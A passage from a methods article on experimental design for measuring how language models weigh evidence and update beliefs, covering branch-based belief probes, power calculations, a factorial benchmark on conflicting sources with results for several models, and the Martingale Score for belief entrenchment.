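Telling the model that software adds the opinion at random removes a possible reason to follow it. Running the test with and without this disclosure shows how much that reason matters. If c is 3 decibans without the disclosure and 1 with it, then 2 decibans may have been a reasonable response to what looked like a real opinion. The remaining deciban is harder to justify, provided the model understood the disclosure.

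The experimenter can also test the effect of the conversation itself by showing or hiding the model's earlier answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and by delivering the same facts in one prompt or turn by turn, as in BayesBench. The equation can include each of these as another cue.

### Read the belief in a separate branch

The experimenter can measure the model's belief without affecting the rest of the conversation by asking about it in a copy and then discarding the copy.

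*Believed but Not Said* (2026) uses this method to study discussions among several models. Because the answers to the private questions never enter the chat, the researchers could reconstruct the context from saved logs and ask again in different words. When they explicitly asked for the model's own answer, 86.4 percent of the false answers stayed false and 9.1 percent became true, so the original wording explained few of the false answers.

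The method also takes little compute. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the software reuses its processing of the shared conversation and processes only the new question. But 83 percent of the readings were close to 0 or 1, meaning a nearly certain "no" or "yes". Small changes are hard to measure with readings this extreme, so a pilot run should be used to check that beliefs start well away from 0 and 1.

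Each question should have its own branch, because questions in the same branch can influence one another. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that asking models for likelihoods before priors and posteriors changed the probabilities they gave, while question order had no such effect on people. Lei and Cooper found that predictions given in one list were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the data than predictions given separately.

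Question timing also matters. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths) compares asking questions while the evidence is being presented with asking only at the end, and finds that models and people respond differently to the timing. Even a private question should therefore be asked at the same point in every condition.

Two questions with the same correct answer can also give different results. Li and colleagues told models a coin's chance of heads, then showed them new flips. The new flips did not change one model's answer when it was asked how many of the next 100 flips would land heads. When asked for the probability that the next flip would land heads, the model gave the stated chance only as much weight as 54 flips. A result that appears with both questions is much more convincing.

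If the model answers with a letter, the experimenter should ask the question again with the options swapped, then average the log-odds of the same option across both orders. If a preference for the letter A multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, this average cancels it exactly. BayesBench averages probabilities instead, which does not cancel it exactly.

Calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies, affects the size of the coefficients. If a model's log-odds are three times too large, b will be 3 even when the updates are otherwise correct. The experimenter can estimate one scaling factor from a separate set of questions with known answers and should use it in every condition, because fitting a new factor for each condition could remove the effect under study.

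### Check that the model noticed

A cue may have no effect because the model ignored it or never registered it. Psychologists use manipulation checks to tell these apart. In the washing machine test, the experimenter could use another branch of the conversation to ask the model how often the light comes on with each fault and who wrote the added sentence. These questions should not come before the main one, since they would draw the model's attention to the cue.

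The checks should also include cases where the right answer is "no difference". A model that always says one of two rates is higher can do well when the rates differ but still fail to recognise that the zero-weight light is useless.

The experimenter also needs to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes methods that transfer easily. A null test compares two sets of answers from the same model under identical conditions, so a reliable analysis should rarely find a difference. A positive control uses a change with a known effect, which the test should detect.

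### Calculate how many conversations to run

The natural unit of analysis is a pair of conversations that are identical except for the cue. Subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation between easy and hard cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of pairs, which reduces here to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the paired differences)² / (shift to detect)²

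To detect a shift of 0.2 when the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, an experimenter needs n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1²/0.2² = 196 pairs. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real shift of that size at 80 percent. Only the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation matters, so 196 pairs are also enough to detect a shift of 1 deciban when the standard deviation is 5 decibans. Detecting half that shift would take four times as many pairs.

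Detecting d takes more data because d is a difference between two differences. In the invented results, d = 0.1 makes the cue's effect 1.2 decibans larger at +6 than at −6. If each paired difference has a standard deviation of 5 decibans and the two are independent, detecting that difference takes about 273 cases, with four conversations per case.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. Suppose the 196 pairs come from 49 cases with four paraphrases each, and results from the same case have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide only about as much information as 78 independent pairs. The analysis should therefore treat each case as a cluster. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the margin of error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

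Repeated sampling reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but it can't replace new cases. Suppose the variance of 1 consists of 0.4 from differences between cases and 0.6 from random variation. Averaging five runs per condition lowers the total to 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52, so the test needs 102 cases instead of 196. But those 102 cases require 1,020 conversations, compared with 392 for the larger set. Repetition is most useful when good cases are hard to write.

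Miller advises against setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice) to zero to remove variation, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can make results less precise. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, rounding each chance to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions.

An effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. With 196 pairs and a standard deviation of 5 decibans, the 95 percent margin of error is 0.7 decibans, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out an effect of half a deciban. To conclude that a cue has no important effect, the experimenter should decide beforehand how small an effect is unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

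### A factorial test with conflicting sources

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) contains the closest existing test to this design. Its 500 fictional cases concern disputed facts, such as whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. A trusted record gives the binder's location in the morning, and later reports describe where it was at noon. The model must choose the location that the evidence supports better.

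Three features vary independently, which gives eight versions of each case:

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | Both sources were right in 7 of 8 earlier cases | Both were right in 4 of 8 |
| Evidence quality | For example, a photo shows the whole identifying tag | The photo shows only part of the tag |
| Shared ancestry | The reports come from separate original records | The reports come from the same record |

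In a further test, two sources disagree and the researchers swap the sources' track records. They also vary the order of the text independently of when the events happened. Separate prompts check whether the model can name the more reliable source, trace each message to its original record and recognise the quality of the evidence. The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled cases. All columns of figures except the first show changes in the models' choices in percentage points, and the last column ignores the direction of the change.

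| Model | Named the better source | Exchanged track records | Reliability | Quality | Separate ancestry | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 99.2% | 0.7 | −0.8 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 48.7 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 94.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

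All five models could almost always name the better source, but swapping the sources' track records reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and almost none of Qwen's. Even in cases where Qwen had passed both checks, the effect of the swap was only 0.7 points, so failure to notice which source was better cannot explain why the effect was so small. Text order carries no information, yet changing it shifted Qwen's choices by 43.7 points.

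These checks cover the factorial part less well, because the two sources in that part always have equal records. Qwen never identified equal records as equal. When asked how many of one source's reports were correct, it gave the right number 70 percent of the time. Its weak response to reliability in the factorial part may therefore come partly from not registering the records.

Zhang and colleagues also added reports in stages. The messengers pass on records faithfully and observe nothing themselves, so only a separate record adds evidence. Each row shows, in percentage points, the effect of one change from the previous stage.

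| Change | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same messenger repeats the report | +17.3 | +2.7 | −23.0 |
| A second messenger passes on the same record instead | +9.7 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| The second messenger has a separate record | +27.0 | +75.0 | +42.3 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern of no response to the first two changes and a clear response to the third. GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to a separate record here but hardly at all in the factorial test, so neither figure measures a fixed weight the model gives to independence.

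The benchmark's main weakness is that it records only choices. A model whose belief falls from 0.95 to 0.60 makes the same choice as before, so an effect of zero does not mean that the evidence had no influence. If a model already chooses one option nearly every time, more evidence for that option can barely change its choices. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for the disputed cases, so their results measure sensitivity but cannot show overreaction or underreaction. The open models answered without reasoning, while the proprietary ones used their providers' settings, which makes comparisons between the two groups unreliable.

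A follow-up with three Qwen models shows the value of using irrelevant text as a control. The researchers added either a table of the relevant facts or irrelevant text of similar length to the prompt. For the Qwen3.5 model above, tested on all 500 cases, the effect of text order fell from 41.8 points to 2.1 with the facts and to 16.0 with the irrelevant text, so most of the reduction did not depend on the facts. The effect of exchanging track records rose from 1.0 to 25.2 points with the facts but did not rise with the irrelevant text. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it further, to 64.4.

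The three Qwen models always answered correctly when a trusted record settled the dispute, so a test that scored only these answers would have missed every difference described above.

### When there is no correct posterior

Many questions have no known likelihood ratio, but Bayes' rule still limits how beliefs can change. The average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current belief, which is called the martingale property. A person who expects new evidence to raise a belief on average should therefore already have raised it.

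In the original washing machine example, the belief that the pump has failed starts at 0.30. There is a 0.285 probability that the machine will hum, and a hum would raise the belief to 0.63. If the machine doesn't hum, the belief falls to 0.17. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.285 × 0.63 + 0.715 × 0.17 = 0.30, the same as the starting belief.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. They collect many earlier and later beliefs and fit

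later belief − earlier belief = constant + M × earlier belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be 0, because the earlier belief should not predict the direction of the change. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If beliefs of 0.50 do not change on average, a score of 0.10 means that a belief of 0.90 rises by an average of 0.04 and a belief of 0.10 falls by the same amount.

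Researchers tested six models on forecasts, opinions from a Reddit debating forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, but the researchers did not establish this link for paper decisions.

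A positive score could also mean that the model's earlier beliefs were underconfident. The martingale property applies to what the model itself expects, so the average change from a given starting belief should be zero over real questions only if the earlier beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose a model starts at 0.60 on forecasts that come true 80 percent of the time, and at 0.40 on forecasts that come true 20 percent of the time. Good reasoning will raise the first group and lower the second, producing a positive score. In forecasting, higher scores are linked with lower accuracy, which counts against this explanation.

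The measurement can also bias the score. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability after each step, so the "beliefs" are an observer's assessments. It received all the steps at once and was told to judge each one using only that step and the earlier ones. If the conclusion influenced its first estimate anyway, that estimate would lean towards the final answer and make the later change look predictable. Other models and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, but the other models could share this bias.

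Random errors in the estimates have the opposite effect. An initial estimate that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. If the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, this alone gives a score of about −0.06, which is as large in magnitude as many of the reported scores. A model with real entrenchment can therefore score near zero.

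A score of zero also does not prove that a model updates well, because a model that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero, as does one whose beliefs change at random. Nor can the score identify which cue changed a belief, since it uses only the size of the beliefs. The models that He and colleagues studied reasoned without new outside evidence, so the results do not show how models respond to another turn from a user.

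*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own sequence of answers. Under this property, the model's belief should not drift in a predictable direction as its answers accumulate in the context. This application is closer to conversational momentum because the answers add no outside evidence.

### Exact tasks and realistic conversations

Like the coin tasks, the washing machine test supplies the rates, so a model could have b = 1 and still misjudge a real user's description of a humming machine.

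Igoe and colleagues test models on real biological findings, which makes their measurement less exact. They add up how far a model's belief moves towards the true outcome. This total can show that the evidence helped, but not how far each finding should have moved the belief.

A compromise is to keep a controlled structure but use more natural language, as Zhang and colleagues did in 80 of their cases. The effect of text order on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 fell from 43.7 points in the tightly controlled cases to 31.9 in the more natural ones, and the effect of separate ancestry on Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 55.0 to 32.1. The two sets contained different cases rather than rewrites of the same ones, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the large changes suggest that a figure from an artificial task may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

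Estimating the coefficient b requires known weights of evidence, which realistic conversations seldom provide. Estimating the effect of a cue requires just two conversations that differ only in that cue, because the model's belief should be the same in both if the cue carries no information. An experimenter can therefore take a real conversation, paste in a second copy of one message or replace the model's earlier answer with a placeholder, and measure how much the model's belief changes without knowing the correct belief.
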